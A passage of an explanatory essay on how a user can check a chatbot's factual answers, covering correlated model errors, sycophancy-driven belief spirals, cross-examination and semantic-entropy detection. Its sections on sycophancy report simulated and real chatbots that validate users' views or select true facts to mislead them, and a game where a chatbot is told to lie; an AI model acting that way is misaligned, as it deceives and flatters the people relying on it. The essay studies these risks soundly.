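p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. If each model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and ρ = 0, both accept 1 per cent of false claims, and the second model misses 10 per cent of the first one's errors. If ρ = 0.36, both accept 4.2 per cent, and the second model misses 42 per cent of the first one's errors.

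Gorbett and colleagues used a probe that reads a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. They measured a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the example, that drop in correlation would reduce shared errors from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. The real gain was smaller and less consistent. Shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Across pairs of models, shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, mainly because some models were much more accurate than others. For someone choosing a second model, accuracy therefore matters more than having a different maker.

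Other measurements show models sharing mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The errors of models from the same company were more alike, but so were those of accurate models from different companies.

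Some wrong options would tempt anyone, so people would also share more errors than random choice would produce. Forecasting allows a comparison with them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Polling a whole panel of models runs into the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. The benchmark for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

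k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes, and at that correlation no number of extra judges could take it past about 2.6. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges of their quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when unanimous. A user who saw nine matching answers would be justified in trusting them more than the panel's usual verdict, which was right 72 per cent of the time, but nowhere near as much as the number nine suggests.

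In law, too, a majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

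Choosing among the models' answers also has a limit. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no vote or other way of selecting one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). Chen gave a mathematics test to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed the same 17 of the 330 problems. That is 5.2 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. The limit applies to the historian only while she chooses among years that models offer, so it no longer applies if she finds the year in an old newspaper.

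### A chatbot that validates its user

So far the historian has asked neutral questions. Once she says what she thinks, her opinion can alter the reply, and the reply can alter her opinion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop, meant to explain cases such as that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He came to suspect that the chatbot was merely agreeing with him, but the spiral continued.

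The simulated user in their model wants to know one fact with two possible values, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Safe is the truth, and she starts at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 per cent of the time and otherwise says they are dangerous.
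2. The bot privately draws two data points, like two headlines from the day's news. Each supports "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe, and with probability 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The bot reports one data point. With probability π it sends whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
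4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The bot has no aim of convincing her either way. It responds only to her latest statement.

A trusting user assumes that every report is an honest random pick. A report that supports "dangerous" therefore multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a report that supports "safe" divides them by 1.5. She starts at odds of 1 to 1, so when the reports for "dangerous" lead by n, her odds on it are 1.5ⁿ to 1. She needs a lead of 12 to pass 99 per cent, at odds of about 130 to 1, because a lead of 11 takes her only to 98.9 per cent. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood at any point in 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

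This rarely happens with an honest bot, since the chance that the false side ever gets 12 reports ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 per cent. It happens half the time with a bot that always validates her and may invent its data. At π = 1 the replies contain no information about vaccines, so what she ends up believing depends largely on the opinions she happens to voice early on.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was a factual bot, which can choose which of its two data points to report but can't invent one. The second was an informed user, who knows that the bot may be validating her but starts with no idea how often. She estimates that rate, π, together with the fact as she goes.

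| User | Bot that may fabricate | Factual bot |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | False certainty becomes more common as π rises, and reaches 50% at π = 1 | Less common, but still above the honest bot's rate from π = 0.1 upwards |
| Informed | Much less common, but above the honest bot's rate for π from 0.1 to 0.5; it declines from 0.6 | Less common than for a trusting user, but above the honest bot's rate from π = 0.2 upwards |

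A trusting user can get stuck in a false belief. Once she is nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in almost every round. If a fraction π of the fabricating bot's replies are validating, the bot confirms her belief in all of those and in 40 per cent of the rest, a total of 0.4 + 0.6π. When π is above 1/6, the bot confirms her belief more than half the time, and the belief tends to sustain itself.

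The factual bot can do this using only true statements, though it needs a higher π, 5/12. Only 40 per cent of the data points support the falsehood, but in 64 per cent of rounds at least one of the two data points does, and a validating bot reports that one.

The informed user does best against extreme sycophancy, because when replies follow her every opinion she can tell that the bot is sycophantic. She then discounts the replies, and her belief stays near 50 per cent. At a moderate π, the bot is informative often enough for her to keep learning from it, so an unlucky run of agreement can still mislead her. Selected truths are harder to spot than inventions, and the factual bot was more dangerous to her than the one that could invent things.

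Chandra and colleagues compare her position to that of a judge facing a prosecutor in a well-known economic model, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's "Bayesian persuasion". In their example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and so gets convictions in 60 per cent of cases, although the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

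The paper takes its rough estimate of π for real chatbots, 50 to 70 per cent, from an earlier measurement of sycophancy. This range probably overstates how often a real reply favours a falsehood, because models in that measurement changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent of cases.

### A similar model, tested on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a related result with a milder bot. Their bot treats the user's stated hypothesis as true and gives her an example drawn at random from what that hypothesis predicts, which she takes for independent evidence. They prove that the average probability given to each hypothesis across many users doesn't change, even though individual users grow more certain. If 100 users each start out 20 per cent confident in the truth and the exchange continues long enough, about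 20 will end up certain of the truth and about 80 certain of something false.

They tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic psychological puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot, GPT-5.1, their current guess and how sure they were, and it gave them another sequence. When the sequences came from a fixed random list, regardless of their guesses, 29.5 per cent found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent did when the chatbot had no instructions about choosing sequences, and 8.4 per cent did when it was told to confirm each guess. When the sequences were chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1 per cent found the rule, which was not reliably better than with confirmation.

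This is good evidence that examples which follow a person's guess can keep them from finding the truth. It is weaker evidence about cross-examination, because the participants had only three rounds and their task was to state guesses, much as the simulated users did. Someone who thought the numbers rise by two could have discovered the mistake by asking about 2, 8, 14.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to chat logs in which users expressed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. A model in which user and chatbot each affected the other matched the logs clearly better than one without the chatbot's effect on the user. This supports the feedback loop as a description of spirals that did occur, but because the logs all contained delusions, they can't show how often a sceptical question about a railway would start a spiral.

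### What the simulated user never does

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. She reasons perfectly about the replies she gets, but she only voices opinions she is inclined to believe, never asks for evidence on the other side, and never consults other sources. A person with ordinary reasoning ability who asked for that evidence and consulted other sources could do better.

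Asking for the other side makes a large difference even within the model. Suppose vaccines are safe and a fabricating bot validates the user half the time. A user who keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous hears agreement in 70 per cent of replies: all of the half that validate her, plus 40 per cent of the rest. She would also hear agreement in 70 per cent of replies if vaccines were dangerous and the bot validated her only a quarter of the time. However long she continues, she can't tell from the replies which case she is in. If she starts saying that vaccines are safe, she will hear agreement 80 per cent of the time if they are safe and 55 per cent if they are dangerous, so a few dozen replies would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

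Even a trusting user benefits from voicing the two opinions in turn, whatever she believes. The validating replies cancel out, so only the honest ones have a net effect, and 60 per cent of those favour the truth. If π is one half, 55 per cent of all replies point the right way. Progress is slow, but she ends up right for any π below 1 if the conversation is long enough. Ralph Losey's advice to lawyers to ask a chatbot for the strongest opposing argument is a practical version of this.

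Outside evidence works faster. If 12 net replies have made a user 99.2 per cent sure of a falsehood, one failed check against a source as reliable as the newspaper in the earlier example, which is right 95 times in 100, would lower that confidence to about 87 per cent. A second, independent failed check would lower it to about 26 per cent. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model of the same loop, in which strong outside evidence can also dislodge an established false belief, and an open and prudent user weakens the feedback.

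The simulation also favours the chatbot because every round brings two new data points about the world. By contrast, twelve replies supporting 1868 from a model without a search tool may all be based on the same guidebook.

### A limit on false certainty

The informed user has a protection that holds however she asks her questions and however long the conversation runs. Let Lₙ be the probability of the first n replies if the falsehood were true, divided by their probability given the actual truth, with both probabilities averaged over her beliefs about π. She starts at even odds, so Lₙ is also her odds on the falsehood after n replies, and she reaches 99 per cent confidence in it exactly when Lₙ reaches 99.

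Now suppose that her beliefs about π are correct, in the sense that bots really do vary in the way she expects. Write P(r | truth) for the probability, given everything said so far, that the next reply is r, and P(r | falsehood) for what that probability would be if the falsehood were true. When r arrives, it multiplies her odds by P(r | falsehood)/P(r | truth). To find the average multiplier, weight each possible reply by how often it really occurs:

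Σ P(r | truth) × P(r | falsehood)/P(r | truth) = Σ P(r | falsehood) = 1.

So on average the next reply leaves her odds on the falsehood unchanged. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. This holds whatever she says or asks, as long as she chooses it based only on what she has seen so far.

Ville's inequality then limits how often her odds can reach a high value. If she stops as soon as they reach 99, their average when she stops can't be more than 1, because they began at 1. If they reach 99 in a share x of conversations, those conversations alone contribute at least 99x to the average, so x is at most 1/99, or about 1 per cent.

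This fits the simulations, in which the informed user was still at greater risk for some values of π. The limit applies to the average over her whole range of expectations, so particular bots can exceed it. If she thinks every π from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but the bots people use are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, the limit rises fivefold, to about 5 per cent. The limit also rises if she begins 80 per cent confident in the falsehood, because her odds then start at 4 instead of 1, which makes the limit 4/99. The trusting user has no such protection, because she is wrong about how the bot chooses its replies.

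A limit on false certainty is also much weaker than a guarantee of convergence. At π = 1, an informed user can question the bot forever and stay near 50 per cent confidence, avoiding delusion without getting closer to the answer. Guaranteeing that she reaches the truth would require some feature of the exchange that makes the right answer prevail. Interactive proofs in computer science have such a feature by design, but an ordinary chat doesn't.

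The calculation also assumes that the historian knows how often unbiased replies are right. A widely copied error in the training text makes that assumption false even without sycophancy. Suppose she expects 60 per cent of a model's unbiased replies to point to the right year, but an error in the guidebooks it was trained on makes 60 per cent of them point to 1868, the wrong year. If she starts undecided between 1868 and 1859 and counts each reply as independent evidence, she will pass 99 per cent confidence in 1868 after 60 replies on average. Asking for both sides in turn won't help, because there is no flattery to cancel out.

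## The view that there is no witness to question

Suppose two elderly residents each tell the historian that the railway came in 1868. If she asks how they know, she may learn that both read it in the same guidebook, so she has one source instead of two. A chatbot without a search tool usually can't tell her which text its date came from. Some critics think this matters more than how often the chatbot is wrong. They argue that cross-examination needs a witness, a person who believes something and has to answer for it, and that a chatbot, like ELIZA, is not such a person.

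### Assertions that someone answers for

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts with what people do when they assert something. On his account, a resident who asserts that the railway came in 1868 implies that she really believes this and that she came to believe it in a way that usually leads to true beliefs. She also opens herself to further questions, such as what she is least sure of, and she may keep thinking about it and later correct herself.

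Listeners remember who turned out to be right about what, and they trust people accordingly. Someone whose claim proves false can admit a mistake, but can't decide afterwards that the claim was never serious. Benson-Tilsen likens this to a courtroom, where the examiner checks one person's testimony against another's and traces hearsay to its source. In his example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only Eve's word for both claims.

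Ralph Losey's advice to lawyers also draws on courtroom practice, but he treats the chatbot as an expert whose opinion someone else will check. Benson-Tilsen is concerned with people whose word we must give some weight without checking it, because most of what we hear from one another is hard to verify.

He argues that model text meets none of these conditions. It has no reputation at stake, and no mind goes on investigating the subject after the text is finished. He also says that people asked about crop rotation or seventeenth-century Spain will generally admit it if they don't know, but that models do so much less often. When he tried models in reproductive biology, they routinely produced misleading or outdated summaries.

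He mainly criticizes people who publish model text as if they had written it. Even if models had minds, he writes, such text would not be "your testimony". He told readers that the essay was mainly about human discourse, with language models as the easiest contrast. He does not deny that models get facts right. In reply to a commenter, he wrote that he had no strong reason to doubt that they have the mental states needed to handle grammar, or the fact that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. He thinks they lack the deeper kind of thinking that produces new concepts.

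LessWrong later adopted a rule aimed at the same problem. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) announced that authors must put model output in marked blocks. The rule doesn't affect the historian, who knows that her text comes from a chatbot. The essay's narrower lesson for her is that she can't treat 1868 as someone's testimony, so the date needs other support.

### What readers replied

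Readers who commented on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objected that a model is easier to question than most sources, since books and dead authors can't answer. If we shouldn't quote anything we can't question, we should stop quoting books. People kept reading even though Plato made much the same complaint about writing, that a text only repeats the same words when you question it.

The reply is right that a chatbot will always give the historian an answer. But she can investigate where the author of an old guidebook got his date for the railway's opening, even though he is dead. She can check, for example, whether he lived in the town or copied an earlier guide. If she asks a chatbot how it arrived at a date, the reasons it gives may not be its real ones.

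Another objection was that in a chat, unlike a single search summary, later replies reflect earlier ones, so a user can challenge the model when it contradicts what it told her before. This is true, and is more than ELIZA's DOCTOR script allowed. One reader went further, arguing that model text always has an author of a kind, because the model has to simulate somebody who would write it. But even if a simulated railway expert gave a perfectly consistent account of the line, the historian would still have to check it against the records.

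The reader who defended chats also warned that anyone can copy a conversation with a model and run it again. A lawyer gets one attempt at questioning a human witness, who remembers being asked. With a model, the lawyer could try different wordings, or have a second model try them, until one produced the desired answer, then delete the failed attempts and show the court only the successful one.

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly in 80 per cent of fresh conversations, independently each time. A lawyer asks once, gets a yes and shows it to the judge. The model is four times as likely to answer yes when that is correct as when it isn't, so a judge who started undecided should now be 80 per cent confident that the answer is yes.

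Now suppose the lawyer was prepared to try up to ten times and show the first yes. If yes is correct, the lawyer is almost certain to get one. If it is wrong, the chance of getting one is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. A yes is therefore only about 1.12 times as likely when it is correct as when it is wrong, and the judge should be about 53 per cent confident that yes is correct. The transcript may be identical in both cases, so the judge can only interpret it by knowing how the lawyer chose it.

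People can do this to themselves without meaning to. If the historian keeps opening new conversations until she gets a date that fits the hotel, she has selected her evidence much as the lawyer did. She can avoid most of this bias by deciding in advance how many times to ask and keeping every answer.

Copying is useful to an honest questioner too. An opposing lawyer with access to the same model could ask it the question a hundred times and show that the answer given in court was rare. A human witness would remember being asked before. But companies change their models, so the version that gave the answer may no longer be available. Repeating the question also shows only how common an answer is, not whether it is true.

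### ELIZA enlarged

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) directly compares today's chatbots with ELIZA in her encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. She accepts that they are more complex than ELIZA and get their patterns from training text instead of handwritten rules, but argues that fundamentally they too only manipulate "linguistic form".

Bender explains why there seems to be a witness. Readers use what they know of the author, as well as the words, to work out what that person must have been trying to convey. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so by reflex even when a machine produced it. Weizenbaum had noticed ELIZA's users making this kind of assumption. If Bender is right, it is part of ordinary reading and sceptical questioners make it too, so some of the good sense in a chatbot's answer may come from the questioner.

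Bender debated the point in March 2025 with Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she argued that a chatbot makes sense only because we make sense of it, and that putting text in and getting text out really tests how closely the system models its training data. Bubeck answered that the only way to judge understanding is to interact with a system and probe how deeply it can go. He also suggested asking whether the chatbot had helped you understand more, instead of whether it understood anything itself.

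That last standard is too easy to meet, because ELIZA has met it. Rapaport describes a session in which a user pretended to be Hamlet. Towards the end, the program repeated an earlier comment, and the chance combination made the user think about the play in a new way. The user learned something even though the program had no information about *Hamlet*.

Bubeck's suggestion to probe is more useful. Replacing "France" with "Atlantis" made no difference to DOCTOR, but it changes a language model's answer, usually appropriately. This difference would remain even if Bender were right about form. A pocket calculator only manipulates the forms of numerals, and people don't distrust its sums for that reason. Rapaport calls the issue of parroting a red herring, since people judge a system by its output. He is discussing whether to call a model intelligent, but his point applies at least as well to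 whether its dates are right.

We can trust a calculator, however, because engineers designed it to follow the rules of arithmetic. Nobody designed a language model so that its most probable sentence about a railway would match the railway's history. Its training makes a match likely for well-documented facts and much less certain for obscure ones. Bender makes the related objection that people assume these systems work as advertised without good evidence, and she wants severe testing before anyone uses them. Her objection would apply even if a model had a mind.

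### Correct answers without a witness

A thermometer has no beliefs and can't explain its readings, but nurses rely on it because its readings depend on the temperature and somebody has checked them against known temperatures. Even a few checks are informative, because a thermometer that is accurate at 35 and 40 degrees is unlikely to be badly wrong at 37. A language model's errors are less evenly spread, so it can give the right date for a hotel and the wrong one for the railway across the street.

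The historian can still test the model as an instrument, provided she tests it on similar questions. Suppose she asks for the dates of 20 local events that she can look up, and 18 answers are right. Her best estimate of the model's accuracy on such dates is 90 per cent, though with only 20 questions the true figure could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 per cent. Accuracy may also be lower for the date she wants, because the events she can easily look up are the ones people have written about most, and the model has probably learned those best.

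Rapaport recalls that when Wikipedia was new, readers worried that they didn't know who wrote the articles or whether anyone had vetted them. They came to trust it anyway, as people who knew the subjects read the articles and found them generally on the right track. But Wikipedia also keeps its corrections. If the historian finds the true date and changes the article, the next reader sees 1859. If she persuades a chatbot in conversation, the model stays the same, and somebody else who asks tomorrow may well get 1868 again. This is a practical consequence of Benson-Tilsen's point about a mind that goes on thinking.

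Some statements are worth nothing without a witness. One of his commenters imagined two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture in arithmetic, which readers can verify for themselves. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model generated both, only the number would still have any value.

The date a railway opened is somewhere in between. Nobody can calculate it, so the evidence for it goes back to people who were there, such as a reporter who watched the first train come in. The historian needs such a witness, but the chatbot doesn't have to be one as long as it leads her to the report.

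### Exposing a machine and exposing a falsehood

People have questioned both ELIZA and language models in the same experiment, the five-minute Turing test that Jones and Bergen ran with 284 participants over 1,023 games. Interrogators who couldn't tell the person from the program would mistake the program for the person half the time.

| Program | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
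| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instruction | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

The bottom two rows rule out reading these figures as a measure of how far language models have come since ELIZA. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can name the capital of France and answer a vast number of other questions that ELIZA can't. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the leading models did much worse without the persona instruction, which told them how to behave but taught them no history or science.

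The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Asking someone about their day is a sensible way to judge whether they are human, which was the interrogators' task, but it doesn't show whether their facts are right. Jones and Bergen don't regard the test as a direct measure of intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a smaller Finnish-language version, completed by 36 people, which a model also passed. This result extends the finding about humanlike conversation to another language.

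Success in the game can even require false answers. If an interrogator asks a program about its weekend, the program has to invent one. In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Turing gave a sample exchange in which the player, asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper he explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The historian already knows that she is talking to a machine and wants accurate answers.

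In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a game closer to her problem. The player questions two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as an offensive message sent from a festival's email account. One chatbot has instructions to always answer truthfully, while the other is allowed to lie. The player can ask each up to four questions before deciding which one to shut down. In 415 completed games, played in Italian over three days, players picked the deceiver 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

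The deceptive chatbot's replies tended to be briefer, more hesitant and less helpful, and a simple rule based on such signs picked it out 75.6 per cent of the time. So most players could have done better by paying attention to how the two chatbots answered. But they couldn't check the answers against anything outside the conversation, as a knowledgeable user normally could, because the incident never happened.

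The historian may not have the same clues. The deceptive chatbot's guarded style probably came from its instructions, which allowed it to lie. A chatbot that gives 1868 because its training text contained that date has no such instructions, and it may answer as fully and helpfully as when it is right.

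## Whether false answers betray themselves by inconsistency

A chatbot that made up the date 1868 on the spot may well give a different one when asked again, while one that learned it from a guidebook will probably repeat it, along with other details that agree with the mistake. The historian can therefore learn more by looking for contradictions if the model invents most of its false answers on the spot than if it holds most of them consistently.

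### One model questions another

Automated cross-examination began with *LM vs LM*, in which Cohen and colleagues had one language model, the examiner, question another, the examinee, about a claim the examinee had made. Both could be the same model with different instructions. An examination had three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions meant to test it. The software puts them to the examinee one at a time.
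2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for at most five turns.
3. The examiner gives its verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". If it gives neither, the claim counts as rejected.

In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim. A typical examination had six or seven questions.

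The researchers used 1,000 factual questions from each of four collections. The table gives results for two of those collections, with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as both examiner and examinee. The last row uses the majority verdict of three examinations.

| Method | TriviaQA: false claims caught | TriviaQA: rejected claims that were false | PopQA: false claims caught | PopQA: rejected claims that were false |
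|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 17.9% | 79.9% | 35.7% | 78.4% |
| Telling the model to say "I don't know" if unsure | 66.5% | 48.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Cross-examination | 80.8% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 87.0% |

The F1 score for each collection is the harmonic mean of its two percentages. On PopQA, cross-examination scored 85.4 and the best of the simpler methods scored 65.2.

For a user, the more important figure is the share of surviving claims that are true. GPT-3.5 answered 45.6 per cent of the PopQA questions correctly, so 1,000 claims would include 456 true ones and 544 false ones. At the rates in the table, the examiner would reject about 457 of the false claims and 68 of the true ones. Of the 475 claims left, 388 would be true, or 82 per cent. The examination would therefore raise the share of true claims from 46 to 82 per cent without any outside source, but nearly one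 surviving claim in five would still be false.

It is less clear how much the follow-up questions contributed. The paper reports that, with GPT-3 in both roles, leaving them out lowered the F1 score on one collection from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 came from three examinations combined, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. On three of the four collections, the version without follow-ups scored within about a point of a single full examination. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from repeating the examination.

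Cohen and colleagues also read 96 of the transcripts. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had given at least one other false answer under questioning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned many false facts that agree with one another. For example, one examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When questioned, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner.

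These two statements are consistent with each other, because both are true of a cube. Someone who knows a little geometry could still expose the mistake. Eight corners with three edges each make 12 edges, because each edge joins two corners. By Euler's formula, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, so the solid would have six faces. But an octahedron has eight faces by definition. The contradiction appears only when somebody brings in the number of faces.

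When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to produce false answers, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica, cross-examination caught 98.6 per cent of those based on TriviaQA questions, compared with 80.8 per cent of the model's ordinary errors. A model that can give the right answer when asked again will soon contradict a false answer it gave on request. Ordinary errors are harder to expose because the model may be unable to give the right answer.

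### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Repeating a question and comparing the replies is simpler than an examination, but a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. Their method samples several answers to a question, usually ten, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

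SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. In the simplest version, this is just the share of the answers that fall into the group.

Suppose the historian collects ten replies about the railway, all worded differently. Six give 1868, three give 1859 and one gives 1861. If she treated every wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten replies. Grouping them by year gives

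−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

If all ten replies gave 1868, the semantic entropy would be 0, even if their wording varied. A high value means the model may be guessing.

The grouping can go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but not the other way round, so the method put the two answers in different groups and raised a false alarm.

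Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true.

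The method is meant to detect what the researchers call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers note that their method doesn't help with errors a model learned from its training data. If the historian's model learned 1868 from a guidebook, the semantic entropy of its answers could be 0.

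### The errors that remain

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that vary between samples from errors that don't. They took a model's most probable answer and 15 further samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A poor result was certain because self-consistent errors, by definition, don't vary. Scores below 0.5 mean these false answers looked more certain than the true ones, some of which did vary.

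More surprisingly, methods that don't compare samples also got worse. When the models judged whether their own answers were true, their AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 on varying errors but only 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Across nine models of increasing size, varying errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. The larger of these models were wrong less often, but repeating the question was less likely to reveal their errors.

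Other researchers have found the same weakness. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama 3 model gave the same output in all ten runs for about 12 per cent of its hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). The paper's remedy is to train models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, including whether the answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased. Its best run scored 0.825 on its own benchmark, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone.

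Long answers bring a further difficulty, because one unsupported claim tends to lead to another. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in models of up to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and this ratio rose with model size. Within a run of unsupported claims, the later ones were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower.

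This could easily happen to the historian. Once a model has produced 1868, it may name a contractor and a first stationmaster that fit that date, with fewer signs of uncertainty than it gave with the date. She would probably do better to ask about the date again in a new conversation than to question the model about the stationmaster.

The models in most of these studies are old or small. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 more recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model tried every question six times, without web search or other tools.

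The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. The stricter test required a model to answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, 16 right answers in total. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this test.

The published figures also show how often failures recur. If w is the share of single tries that fail, and a is the share of questions on which all four tries fail, then a/w is the chance that after one try fails, three more will all fail too.

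| Model | Single tries that fail | Four tries that all fail | Chance that three more tries fail after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, fails far more often than the others, but after about half of its failures, a user who tried three more times would see at least one right answer. GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest, hardly ever fails, but when it does, trying again almost never gives a right answer. The wrong answers sometimes differ, though, so a user might still notice the inconsistency.

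These figures may not apply to a question about the date of a railway. The researchers picked questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Miscounting the mugs in a picture is a different problem from having learned a false date. But the exam does show that the best models still make persistent errors, even on easy questions.

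A user could have caught some of the mistakes in the exam by reading the working in a single reply, without asking anything further. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures on simple text procedures such as reordering letters, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these failures, the steps in the reply led to the right result, but the final answer was different.

### Changing the question

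Rewording a question was often more useful than repeating it. For the 12 best models, in 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure, the model gave wrong answers to only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly on every try. However, variants could have different correct answers, since changing a picture can change the number of mugs. A user who saw a wrong answer to one variant and right answers to the others might therefore notice no contradiction. To produce a contradiction, the historian needs questions whose answers constrain each other, such as what year the railway opened and how old the hotel was at the time.

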